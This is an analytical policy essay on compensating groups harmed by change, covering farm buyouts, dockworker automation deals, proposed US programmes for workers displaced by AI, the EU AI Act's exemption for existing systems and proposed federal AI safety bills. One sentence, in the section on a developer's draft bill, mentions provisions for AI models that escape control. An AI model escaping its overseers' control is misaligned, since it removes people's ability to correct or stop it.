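The farmers who joined the Dutch farm closure schemes were often close to retirement and had no successor. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Livestock housing emissions decreased by 18%, half due to farm closure schemes* (2026) found that 8 per cent of pig farmers took part in a scheme, compared with 5 per cent of poultry farmers and 2 per cent of cattle farmers. Cattle farmers were the least likely to take part, even though they produce 69 per cent of the emissions within a kilometre of vulnerable nature areas.

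The schemes account for half of the 18 per cent fall in emissions from livestock housing between 2019 and 2025. The government made €4.2 billion available over that period, according to Agriland's *Dutch farmers offered €4.2bn since 2019 in 'termination' schemes*. But the advisers thought the largest group of participants had brought their retirement forward by a few years at most. Some farmers may even have delayed retiring to qualify, since the government announced the general scheme in April 2020 and kept it open until December 2023.

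The money did not end the political conflict. In March 2023 a new farmers' party, BBB, won more votes than any other party in the provincial elections. The government was paying individual farmers to leave, and those who stayed had as much reason as before to oppose limits on their herds. The buyouts nevertheless continued, run by a BBB minister from 2024, and in July 2026 the European Commission approved another €715 million for closures, the farming site 3tres3 (2026) reported.

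### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

American dockworkers on the West Coast negotiated through a union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which could close every major port on the coast. Its work rules protected jobs by slowing the work. Gangs often had more men than they needed, and if cargo arrived on a pallet, dockworkers might unload it and then load it again themselves. By the late 1950s the union's leader, Harry Bridges, thought machines would come anyway and that members should sell these rules while they were still worth something.

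In October 1960 the union and the employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It allowed employers to bring in machines, shrink the gangs and stop the double handling. In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund over about five and a half years and promised not to lay off any fully registered dockworker because of the changes. If new methods reduced the available work, the fund would top up those workers' pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,920 on top of his pension, or leave a few years earlier with monthly payments. Members approved the deal by about two to one.

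Employers saved far more from the agreement than they paid into it. By 1965 the ports handled roughly 40 per cent more cargo per hour of work, and much of the gain came from ending the old work rules rather than from new machines. Trade was growing quickly, so the fund never had to top up anyone's pay. In 1966 the union shared out the unused money, around $1,200 a man, and accepted a new five-year agreement with larger retirement payments and no pay guarantee.

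The timing was bad, because shipping containers spread over the next few years and warehouses far from the docks took over much of the packing and unpacking. Employers also began to hire skilled crane operators permanently, bypassing the union hall that shared out the work among members. On 1 July 1971 the ILWU began its first coast-wide strike since 1948. It lasted 134 days, not counting a court-ordered break. The settlement brought back a weekly pay guarantee.

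The 1960 agreement kept the peace for almost 11 years. Its terms resemble what Pelc's respondents liked, since the money came from employers and nobody had to leave, but the union's continuing power was probably more important. The dockworkers were still at the ports and could strike if employers stopped paying, whereas Alberta's coal miners lost their leverage as they scattered into other jobs.

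Partly registered and casual dockworkers, who did some of the hardest jobs, had no claim on the fund. Employers and established members had agreed to shrink the workforce these men hoped to join.

### Recent contracts on automation and AI

Dock unions have since taken different approaches to automation. On the West Coast, the ILWU accepted fully automated terminals in its 2008 contract in exchange for better benefits. Its 2023 contract kept employers' right to automate and raised pay by 32 per cent over six years. Studies funded by the employers and by the union have reached different conclusions about whether the automated terminals have reduced work for union members.

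The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, has been much less willing to accept automation in exchange for money. It went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a 61.5 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides put off the question of automation until January 2025, when they agreed to keep a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce some semi-automated cranes, but they have to add workers with them. Employers had already conceded the pay rise by then, so they had little left to offer for more freedom to automate.

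Film and television unions have mostly bargained over how studios may use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. Its contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica. A studio that used the replica in place of the actor on the same production had to pay the actor for the days they would have worked. This removed most of the wage savings, and so much of the reason to replace the actor.

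Both contracts ran until 2026, and their protections had gaps. A studio that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer, not based on any one actor, only had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain. Some actors thought this too weak. Of the actors who voted, 78 per cent approved their contract, compared with 99 per cent of the writers. A company that makes films with AI and never signs a union contract does not have to follow these rules. The dockworkers had less to fear from non-union competitors, because ships still had to use a port.

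AI can also weaken a strike if it lets a company keep producing an actor's voice while the actor is on the picket line. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video-game contract, which followed a strike of almost eleven months, lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies cannot use their replicas to generate new material. This protects the union's ability to enforce the rest of the deal by striking, an ability the dockworkers already had in 1960 without negotiating for it. Most workers whom AI may replace have no such power, since only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

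## Plans to compensate workers displaced by AI

Without a strong union, most workers who lose their jobs to AI will depend on whatever help the government provides. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers six bills from the year to March 2026. These focused on collecting data and supporting training. Later bills would offer longer benefits, public jobs or shares in AI companies. None had become law by late October 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

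### Benefits for workers replaced by AI

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) in December 2025. It would have the Labor Department study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, drawing on lessons from the programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. The bill authorises $1 million for the study but no money for benefits.

Much of the study under the PREPARE Act would concern who should qualify. It would examine what evidence would be enough, whether officials should judge individuals or whole groups, and whether they could use AI to help decide. It would also consider preliminary approval, which could get money to people in days, whereas decisions in the trade programme often took months. But if officials later found that AI had not caused the job loss, they would have to reclaim money that an unemployed person had probably spent,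 or write it off.

The bill also suggests pilots that assign help at random. This would be a cheap improvement on the trade programme, which ran for decades before anyone convincingly measured its effect on earnings.

### Benefits after any job loss

Other plans would help people who lose their jobs for any reason. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), it would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Officials would not have to determine why anyone lost their job. Longer benefits give people less reason to take a new job quickly, but this matters less when jobs are scarce.

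The national unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for extending benefits, because large job losses in a few occupations may barely change it. The US labour force is about 170 million people. If AI put 500,000 translators, illustrators and call-centre workers out of work, and none of them found another job, the rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which might not be enough to extend their benefits.

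*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, proposes larger and longer unemployment benefits, more consistent eligibility rules, and changes to employers' incentives. American employers generally pay more unemployment tax when more of their former workers claim benefits, so they have a reason to dispute claims. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that these tax increases are often capped, so a company that lays off many workers may not cover the full cost. Raising the cap would discourage layoffs, but it would also give employers more reason to dispute claims.

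The Economic Policy Institute has doubts about a separate programme for workers displaced by AI, because officials would struggle to define who qualifies and Congress would have to keep renewing it. Congress might not do so, since it let the trade programme close to new workers in 2022.

Ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out many people whom AI could hurt. Many freelancers do not pay into it and cannot expect benefits from it. It also does not normally cover people looking for a first job or returning to work after a long break. The think tank Equitable Growth wants policymakers to support both groups.

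Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) tries to reach some of them by giving priority to several groups, including people whose hours or earnings have fallen and recent graduates who face weak hiring. Officials would identify these groups from data such as wage records and hiring trends, and workers would not have to prove that AI was the main cause. The bill would pay mostly for training and offer only "limited" transition assistance, so it would do much less than Wyden's to help workers pay a mortgage.

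### Insurance against lower pay

Unemployment benefit stops when a worker finds a job, even one that pays much less. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance for workers displaced by AI. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, includes federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. Its example is a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation and finds another at a much lower wage.

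The cost depends heavily on how many people claim. Suppose one million workers a year take jobs that pay $10,000 less, and the government covers half the difference for two years. Each worker who claimed would receive $10,000 in total, so each year's group would cost $10 billion if everyone claimed and $4 billion if only 40 per cent did.

Wage insurance paid for itself in the trade programme by getting people back to work sooner. It might not if AI displaced many people in the same occupation at once, since they would compete for fewer openings. Third Way's version would also need somebody to decide whether AI caused the lower pay.

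### Taxes on AI

Three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. AI companies usually charge their largest customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever was greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeded 5 per cent.

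A new Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, unions and non-profit groups to employ people in areas such as housing construction and child care. This could help graduates who have never had a job.

At its starting rate of 3 per cent, the tax would pay for few jobs. If companies had $100 billion of taxable revenue, it would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at an assumed $60,000 per job per year. Jobs for a million people would cost $60 billion a year, or 60 per cent of that revenue.

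The bill's lead sponsor, Greg Casar, wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses as well as fund jobs. It seems too small to slow them. If an AI system costs $10,000 a year and replaces an employee who costs $60,000, a 3 per cent tax adds at most $300 a year to the price of the AI.

In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of workers. This is true of the tax's automatic increases, but AI companies could earn a lot from products that replace no workers, and they would still owe the basic tax.

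Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September 2026, would use money from the industry to set up an AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for training and national service jobs. The bill would also strengthen unemployment benefits. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the Teamsters union and a former president of Microsoft, among others. Warner would instead tie his levy to AI infrastructure, to avoid taxing the use of AI directly.

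Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would pay everyone $1,000 a month, whether or not they had lost a job. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, the plan would take half the stock of AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year and put it into a public fund. Paying everyone avoids disputes over who qualifies, but it matches payments poorly to losses. A worker who used to earn $5,000 a month and now gets $1,000 is still $4,000 short, while people who have lost nothing receive the same amount.

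| Plan | Trigger | Benefit | Funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance | Harm from AI, by a test still to be designed | To be decided, possibly credits for retraining | $1 million, for a study only | Bill in a Senate committee |
| Wyden's unemployment bill | Any covered job loss, with an extension if unemployment jumps | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Unemployment insurance system | Introduced in the Senate |
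| Economic Policy Institute | Any covered job loss | Larger and longer benefits | Unemployment insurance system | Think-tank proposal |
| Warner's transition fund | Labour-market data, without proof of cause | Training accounts, limited transition aid, grants to employers | Levy tied to AI infrastructure | Introduced in the Senate |
| Third Way's wage insurance | Lower pay in a new job because of AI, above a certain age | Top-up to wages | Federal government | Think-tank proposal |
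| Token tax | Need for work, with a higher tax rate when unemployment rises | Jobs paid for by grants | Tax on AI tokens or revenue | Bill in two House committees |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Job loss or difficulty starting a career | Training, national service jobs, stronger unemployment benefits | AI industry | Introduced in the Senate |
| Sanders's wealth fund | None | Payments to everybody | One-time tax paid in stock | Introduced in the Senate |

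A dedicated fund does not always protect the money. Warner's bill allows spending only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts", so a later Congress could collect the levy and refuse to release the money. The token tax would also pay into a trust fund, according to a PolicyRisk summary, but a later Congress could repeal the tax.

Taxing AI companies to help workers may also create new opponents. An AI developer that might have accepted a safety law has more reason to fight it if it comes with a tax. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether they supported the proposed taxes.

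### Which job losses are due to AI?

A layoff often has several causes. Suppose an insurance company starts using AI to process claims, loses a large customer in the same year, and cuts 100 jobs. Either event alone would have led it to cut 60. The AI caused 40 job losses if we count only the jobs that would have survived without it, and 60 if we count all the jobs it would have eliminated by itself. Both counts are reasonable, but neither identifies which workers would have kept their jobs without the AI.

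The PREPARE Act would get its figures from employers. US law requires larger companies to give notice of mass layoffs. Under the bill, a company would have to state in the notice if AI was a substantial factor and give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of the job losses that AI caused.

Even if a company honestly reports what percentage of its layoffs were due to AI, that figure does little to help the government decide who gets benefits. If the company attributes 40 per cent to AI, the government must still pay everyone who was laid off, pay nobody, or find some way to pick out 40 in every 100.

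Companies also have reasons to misreport whether AI caused a layoff. A company that wants to impress investors may attribute job cuts to AI when the real cause was falling sales. Another may leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first few months no company answered yes. If a tax or the cost of benefits depended on the answer, companies would have even more reason to say no. The token tax bill has this problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it would tax a company that runs one only if the company uses it to reduce workforce costs.

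Some losses would not appear in the notices. A copywriting agency may close because its clients now use AI, even if the agency never did. A law firm that used to hire 20 graduates a year may hire 12 and lay nobody off. If hundreds apply, none of those rejected can show that they would have got one of the eight missing jobs.

GovAI considers it an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to be displaced. Better data would still help policymakers see which occupations are shrinking. The PREPARE Act would fund forecasts of employment over two, four and eight years for at least 15 occupations. A government could then offer training to workers from a shrinking occupation without determining why each one lost a job.

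### One thousand job losses under two rules

Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI. Both programmes pay $20,000 to each person they approve. The error rates and administrative costs are assumptions, chosen only to show how the rules differ.

Under the cause-based rule, investigators wrongly reject 30 per cent of the people who lost their jobs to AI and wrongly approve 10 per cent of the others. Under the general rule, everyone should qualify, but mistakes and missing paperwork exclude 5 per cent. Each decision costs $1,000 under the cause-based rule and $100 under the general rule.

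| | Cause-based rule | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| People displaced by AI who get help | 210 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Other people who get help | 70 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Cost of benefits | $5.6 million | $19 million |
| Cost of decisions | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Total cost | $6.6 million | $19.1 million |

The cause-based rule costs about a third as much as the general rule and reaches most of the workers displaced by AI, but it leaves out 90 of them, while the general rule leaves out only 15. If the general programme had only $6.6 million to spend, it could pay each of its 950 recipients about $6,800, much less than recipients get under the cause-based rule.

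The case for a cause-based rule is weaker when AI causes few of the losses. If AI caused only 50 of the 1,000 job losses, the same investigators would approve 35 people displaced by AI and 95 others. Nearly three-quarters of the recipients would have lost their jobs for other reasons.

It is weaker still if workers depend on someone else to file a petition for them, as many did in the trade programme. If nobody files for half of the original 300, the number who get help falls from 210 to 105.

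A general rule therefore seems better for basic income support, where a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for rent. A cause-based rule makes more sense for a small extra benefit, or if voters will pay to help people displaced by AI but not other unemployed people. Neither rule would help the graduates the law firm did not hire.

Solon and Gramm (2026) reject compensating workers displaced by AI, arguing that earlier programmes did little for workers changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. They are too pessimistic about the trade programme, which raised earnings for several years, but their criticism of its training costs is stronger.

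### What the payments might make people accept

Payments to displaced workers might reduce political resistance to AI, such as the bill Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 to halt the construction of new AI data centres. A voter who could count on a year's income after losing a job might see less need for such a ban.

Compensation might also reduce demand for regulation, which some supporters of compensation would welcome. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has set up a $500 million fund to help workers through the transition, with Anthropic among its first partners. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she argues against slowing AI development. Her fund is large for a charity, but it would provide $500 each if divided among a million displaced workers.

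Sanders's U.S. Senate bill quotes proposals from AI companies. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund. These proposals may be sincere, but an AI company would also benefit if they made voters less interested in restricting its products.

Politicians have so far talked much more about promoting or controlling AI than about compensating people. *Meeting the Coming Wave*, published in September 2026, analyses about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of them that connected AI to work. The model then classified the responses speakers proposed, without information about the speakers' parties. Human coders checked a sample, and their labels mostly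 matched the model's.

Support for adopting and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the proposed responses. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 per cent, training for 20.6 per cent and compensation for 2.3 per cent. The few mentions of compensation were mostly about income support, and the rest were about shorter working hours. In one, Canada's New Democratic Party linked job losses from AI to employment insurance.

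The 2.3 per cent figure makes compensation look rarer than it is, because the study counts retraining separately. Employee retraining made up a little under half of the training category, or about 9 per cent of all responses. Adding it brings the total to roughly 12 per cent, still about half the share for regulation.

The parties differed mainly over whether AI threatens workers. The radical left described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and usually wanted to regulate it. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly saw an opportunity. So did the radical right, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards promoting AI, while greens split evenly between promotion and regulation.

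The study missed the recent American proposals because it ended before Sanders, Warner, Casar, Kelly and Wyden introduced their bills. It also covered only the lower house in countries with two chambers, so it would have excluded senators' speeches anyway. It would have classified as regulation any tax meant to discourage companies from replacing workers. Politicians may say more about compensation once there are large, visible groups of displaced workers to ask for it.

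Its results suggest that compensation would meet only part of the demand for regulation. When speakers described AI as a threat to workers, just over half of what they said concerned lost jobs and income, and another fifth concerned control in the workplace, such as monitoring by algorithms. Among calls for regulation, only 27 per cent were about protecting people from displacement, while 36 per cent were about copyright, the media and creative work. Payments to displaced workers would not address a novelist's objection to a company training AI on her books. All of these figures are rough because they come from an exploratory part of the analysis.

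Survey findings differ on what workers worried about technology want. *Meeting the Coming Wave* cites research in which people at risk from automation supported compensation, though not necessarily training, and other studies that found support for slowing technology down. In one of the latter, Aina Gallego and colleagues surveyed workers in Spain and found that those worried about technology preferred to slow technological change but were no more likely than others to demand compensation. An experiment within the survey also found little evidence that such worries increase demand for compensation.

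These surveys do not establish whether offering compensation would change anyone's mind about regulation. A better test would be to promise randomly chosen respondents a year's pay if AI took their job, and then ask all respondents whether the government should restrict AI.

Compensation could also help pass AI rules that eliminate jobs. If a safety law stopped the construction of a data centre, electricians and builders would lose work because of the law, not AI. A secure promise of aid might win support for the law, as with the pollution rule in Gazmararian and Tingley's survey. A programme for people replaced by AI would not cover these workers, but they could claim under a general compensation rule, or the safety law could include its own fund for them.

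### Compensation in place of a say

One objection to compensation is that it may substitute for giving workers a say in how employers use AI. It helps people who leave, but the employer still decides how AI affects those who stay. *Meeting the Coming Wave* points out that workers can lose power long before they could claim a benefit, for example when software monitors their tasks or replaces their professional judgment.

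Sperling (2026), who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on the economy, makes a related complaint in *On AI*. He writes that Silicon Valley leaders offered universal basic income as a way to live with permanently higher unemployment, when the goal should be full employment. He supports both the token tax and Kelly's bill, which would create jobs. Many Americans would probably agree, since they value work for more than the pay.

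In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) replies that compensation can give workers more power. Around 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American union federation, wanted support for people displaced by machines and influence over how companies introduced the machines. Since then union membership has fallen from about a third of workers to about a tenth, and a smaller share of the unemployed claim benefits.

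His plan would let certified unions and other worker organisations run unemployment funds. Workers could choose one of these or the state's fund, and their contributions would go to the fund they chose. Each organisation would pay benefits, arrange training and help people find jobs, which would bring it into contact with workers it might later organise. A poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

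The mechanism is plausible, since union membership has stayed relatively high in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, where unions have long been closely linked to unemployment funds. But running a fund would not give a union the right to be consulted about AI. The union would first have to recruit enough members to bargain with employers. That could take many years, and AI may change workers' jobs much sooner.

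A government could get results faster by attaching conditions to the money. Warner's bill offers grants to employers that keep, redeploy or help their workers, but only if they consult those workers and accept that the government can recover misused funds. An employer that does not want to consult its workers can turn the grant down. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would be harder to avoid. Anthropic's proposal, as quoted in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, would use such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as to share its wealth. That would give the public a say, but the employees of a company that merely buys AI would get one only if the fund's managers pressed for it.

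## What AI developers can be offered for accepting rules

AI developers lose from rules on AI, unlike displaced workers, who lose from AI itself. Developers also have enough money and influence to delay those rules. The European Union already exempts many AI systems that reach the market before its rules apply. In the United States, two competing proposals, one written by an AI developer, would give AI developers new duties and protect them from some state laws in return.

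### Europe's exemption for systems already on sale

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some, such as software that ranks job applicants, count as high-risk because of how people use them. Others are safety components of products such as toys and medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. Many of these companies are not AI developers, and some build their products on models they rent from developers.

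Article 111 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems and models that were on the market before the relevant rules applied. Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private users | The day the high-risk rules begin | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The day the high-risk rules begin | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
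| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and asylum databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated |

Article 111 gives an exemption with no end date only to private users' high-risk systems. It gives AI developers less, mainly a two-year delay for their older models, many of which will be obsolete before it ends. The grace period for marking AI-generated content is shorter still, and the European Commission had proposed a period two months longer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

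The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and with the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

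Postponing the rules also gave companies longer to qualify for the exemption. The old Article 111 had a single cut-off for all high-risk systems, 2 August 2026, while the new version uses the date the rules begin for each type of system. The cut-off therefore moved by 16 months for hiring software and by two years for AI in medical devices, although the rules for those devices were postponed by only one year.

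The exemption also covers copies not yet sold. Under a recital in the amending law, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units afterwards. A company with exempt hiring software can therefore sell it to any private employer in Europe, whereas the owner of an exempt power station could not build more under the same exemption.

### Two identical systems, one day apart

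Suppose two companies have built the same hiring software for private employers. Company A makes its first sale on 1 December 2027 and Company B on 2 December.

| Event | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | No high-risk duties | Must meet every high-risk requirement beforehand |
| A bank buys the software in 2029 | Exempt, as the same type and model | Covered |
| A small bug fix in 2029 | Probably still exempt | Covered |
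| A major redesign in 2030 | Must now comply in full | Covered, and may need a new assessment |
| No redesign by 2035 | Still exempt | Covered |

The Act's outright bans, along with data-protection and discrimination law, apply to both companies throughout.

AI products usually go out of date much faster than power stations, which shortens the exemption. Suppose compliance costs €150,000 a year, and each year of progress in AI makes a redesign worth another €60,000 a year in profit. Ignoring the cost of the redesign itself, Company A will keep its old design until the profit it is missing exceeds the compliance cost it avoids, which takes

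150,000 / 60,000 = 2.5 years.

If progress added only €15,000 a year, Company A would wait ten years. It may also have less choice about how long to wait. If it rents its model from an AI developer and the developer retires that model, Company A will have to switch to another, which could well count as a significant change.

Still, for those two and a half years Company A sells an older product than it would have with no law. The exemption for old American power stations had the same perverse effect. A company might even put off correcting a bias against some applicants for fear of losing its exemption.

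It is not clear which updates would end a system's exemption. A recital in the original Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification". The Act defines that partly by whether the company planned for the change in its first compliance assessment, but an exempt system may never have been assessed. In its position paper *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, asks that limited updates not count. That would let companies fix bugs without losing the exemption, but it would also let them replace a product piece by piece, as some power companies did with their boilers.

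### Loophole or legal certainty?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He expects companies to rush their riskiest systems to market, because those would otherwise face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system released before the cut-off might stay exempt indefinitely. The incentive to rush is probably strongest for products that are nearly finished, since few companies could bring a release forward by years.

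The original Act's recital justifies the exemption as a way to provide legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for existing users. DIGITALEUROPE adds that companies cannot realistically comply before the standards exist, and usually need at least a year after publication to apply them. Some products, such as medical devices, also take so long to certify that treating each unit separately makes little sense.

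These are good reasons for a delay but not for an exemption that may never end. If a private hospital needs several years to replace a system, the law can allow that time. The EU did this for public authorities, whose systems are probably no easier to replace. A similar deadline for private users would have kept most of the certainty.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, argues that the postponement did not provide certainty either, because companies still have to prepare. The groups would have preferred earlier guidance and better-funded authorities. They also worry that industry has learned it can reopen a law before it applies. That worry seems justified. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare, and if few companies are ready in late 2027, the case for postponing again will look stronger.

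### What two American bills would trade

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues. It covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

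The very largest developers would also need continuing assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. According to a summary by BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, the bill would preempt state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for such risks. States would keep their powers over consumer and child protection.

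Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence to assess the largest developers | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
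| Stopping a dangerous model | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Updating the rules | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Preempts those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Preempts similar laws, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

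Both proposals would preempt much the same state safety laws, but the public would get less in return under Anthropic's. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic's draft is better in some respects, and Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways to handle models that escape control or automate AI research.

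The requirement for a court order would be especially valuable to Anthropic, which had to disable its two most advanced models in June 2026 after a government order that it considered unjustified. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide without deferring to the department, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

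Suppose a court takes ten days to rule and an AI model earns $5 million a day. Pausing the model until the ruling costs the developer $50 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster during those ten days, leaving it running has an expected cost to the public of $100 million, so the pause is worthwhile. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected cost is only $30 million and the pause does more harm than good. A reasonable compromise would let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after two weeks unless a judge extends it. This would protect the public while the court decides, and limit how long officials could use the power against a company they dislike.

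After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said the draft left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz worries that the draft could become the starting point for negotiations, which is a fair concern because Congress may well settle on something between a developer's draft and the existing bill.

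### The price of preemption

Federal preemption of state AI rules is a tempting offer because it needs no public money and spares developers extra work that makes nobody safer, such as reporting the same incident to several states in different formats. In June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. At least one leading developer has therefore accepted that trade in principle.

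Developers will give up less for preemption if they can defeat state laws in other ways. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The state's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. If relief from a state law is worth 100 to a developer, and the developer thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting that relief in court, a guarantee from Congress adds only 40.

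Preemption can also last much longer than the problem it solves. Congress may take years to update a federal law, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department revise its requirements, but under Anthropic's draft, stronger rules would generally need a new act of Congress. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, who objects that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". The objection is strong because models change every few months.

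Putting an end date on preemption would help. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, restricted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even so, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that its sweeping preemption outweighed the best federal safety framework yet proposed. Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

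### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also promise that a developer that follows the rules will not have to pay if its model causes harm. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework covers liability protections as well as preemption, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. A Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would have protected developers that published technical details of their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

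Granting developers immunity from liability risks moral hazard. Suppose $8 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A developer that has to pay for the accident would run the tests, because they save it $10 million on average. If it is immune once it has published a report and passed an audit, the tests save it nothing.

The case for some protection from liability is that courts may be unpredictable, and a developer that took every sensible precaution could still be ruined by a lawsuit. A milder form of protection would treat compliance with the rules as evidence of reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The developer would have an easier defence but would still pay damages if it had ignored an obvious danger.

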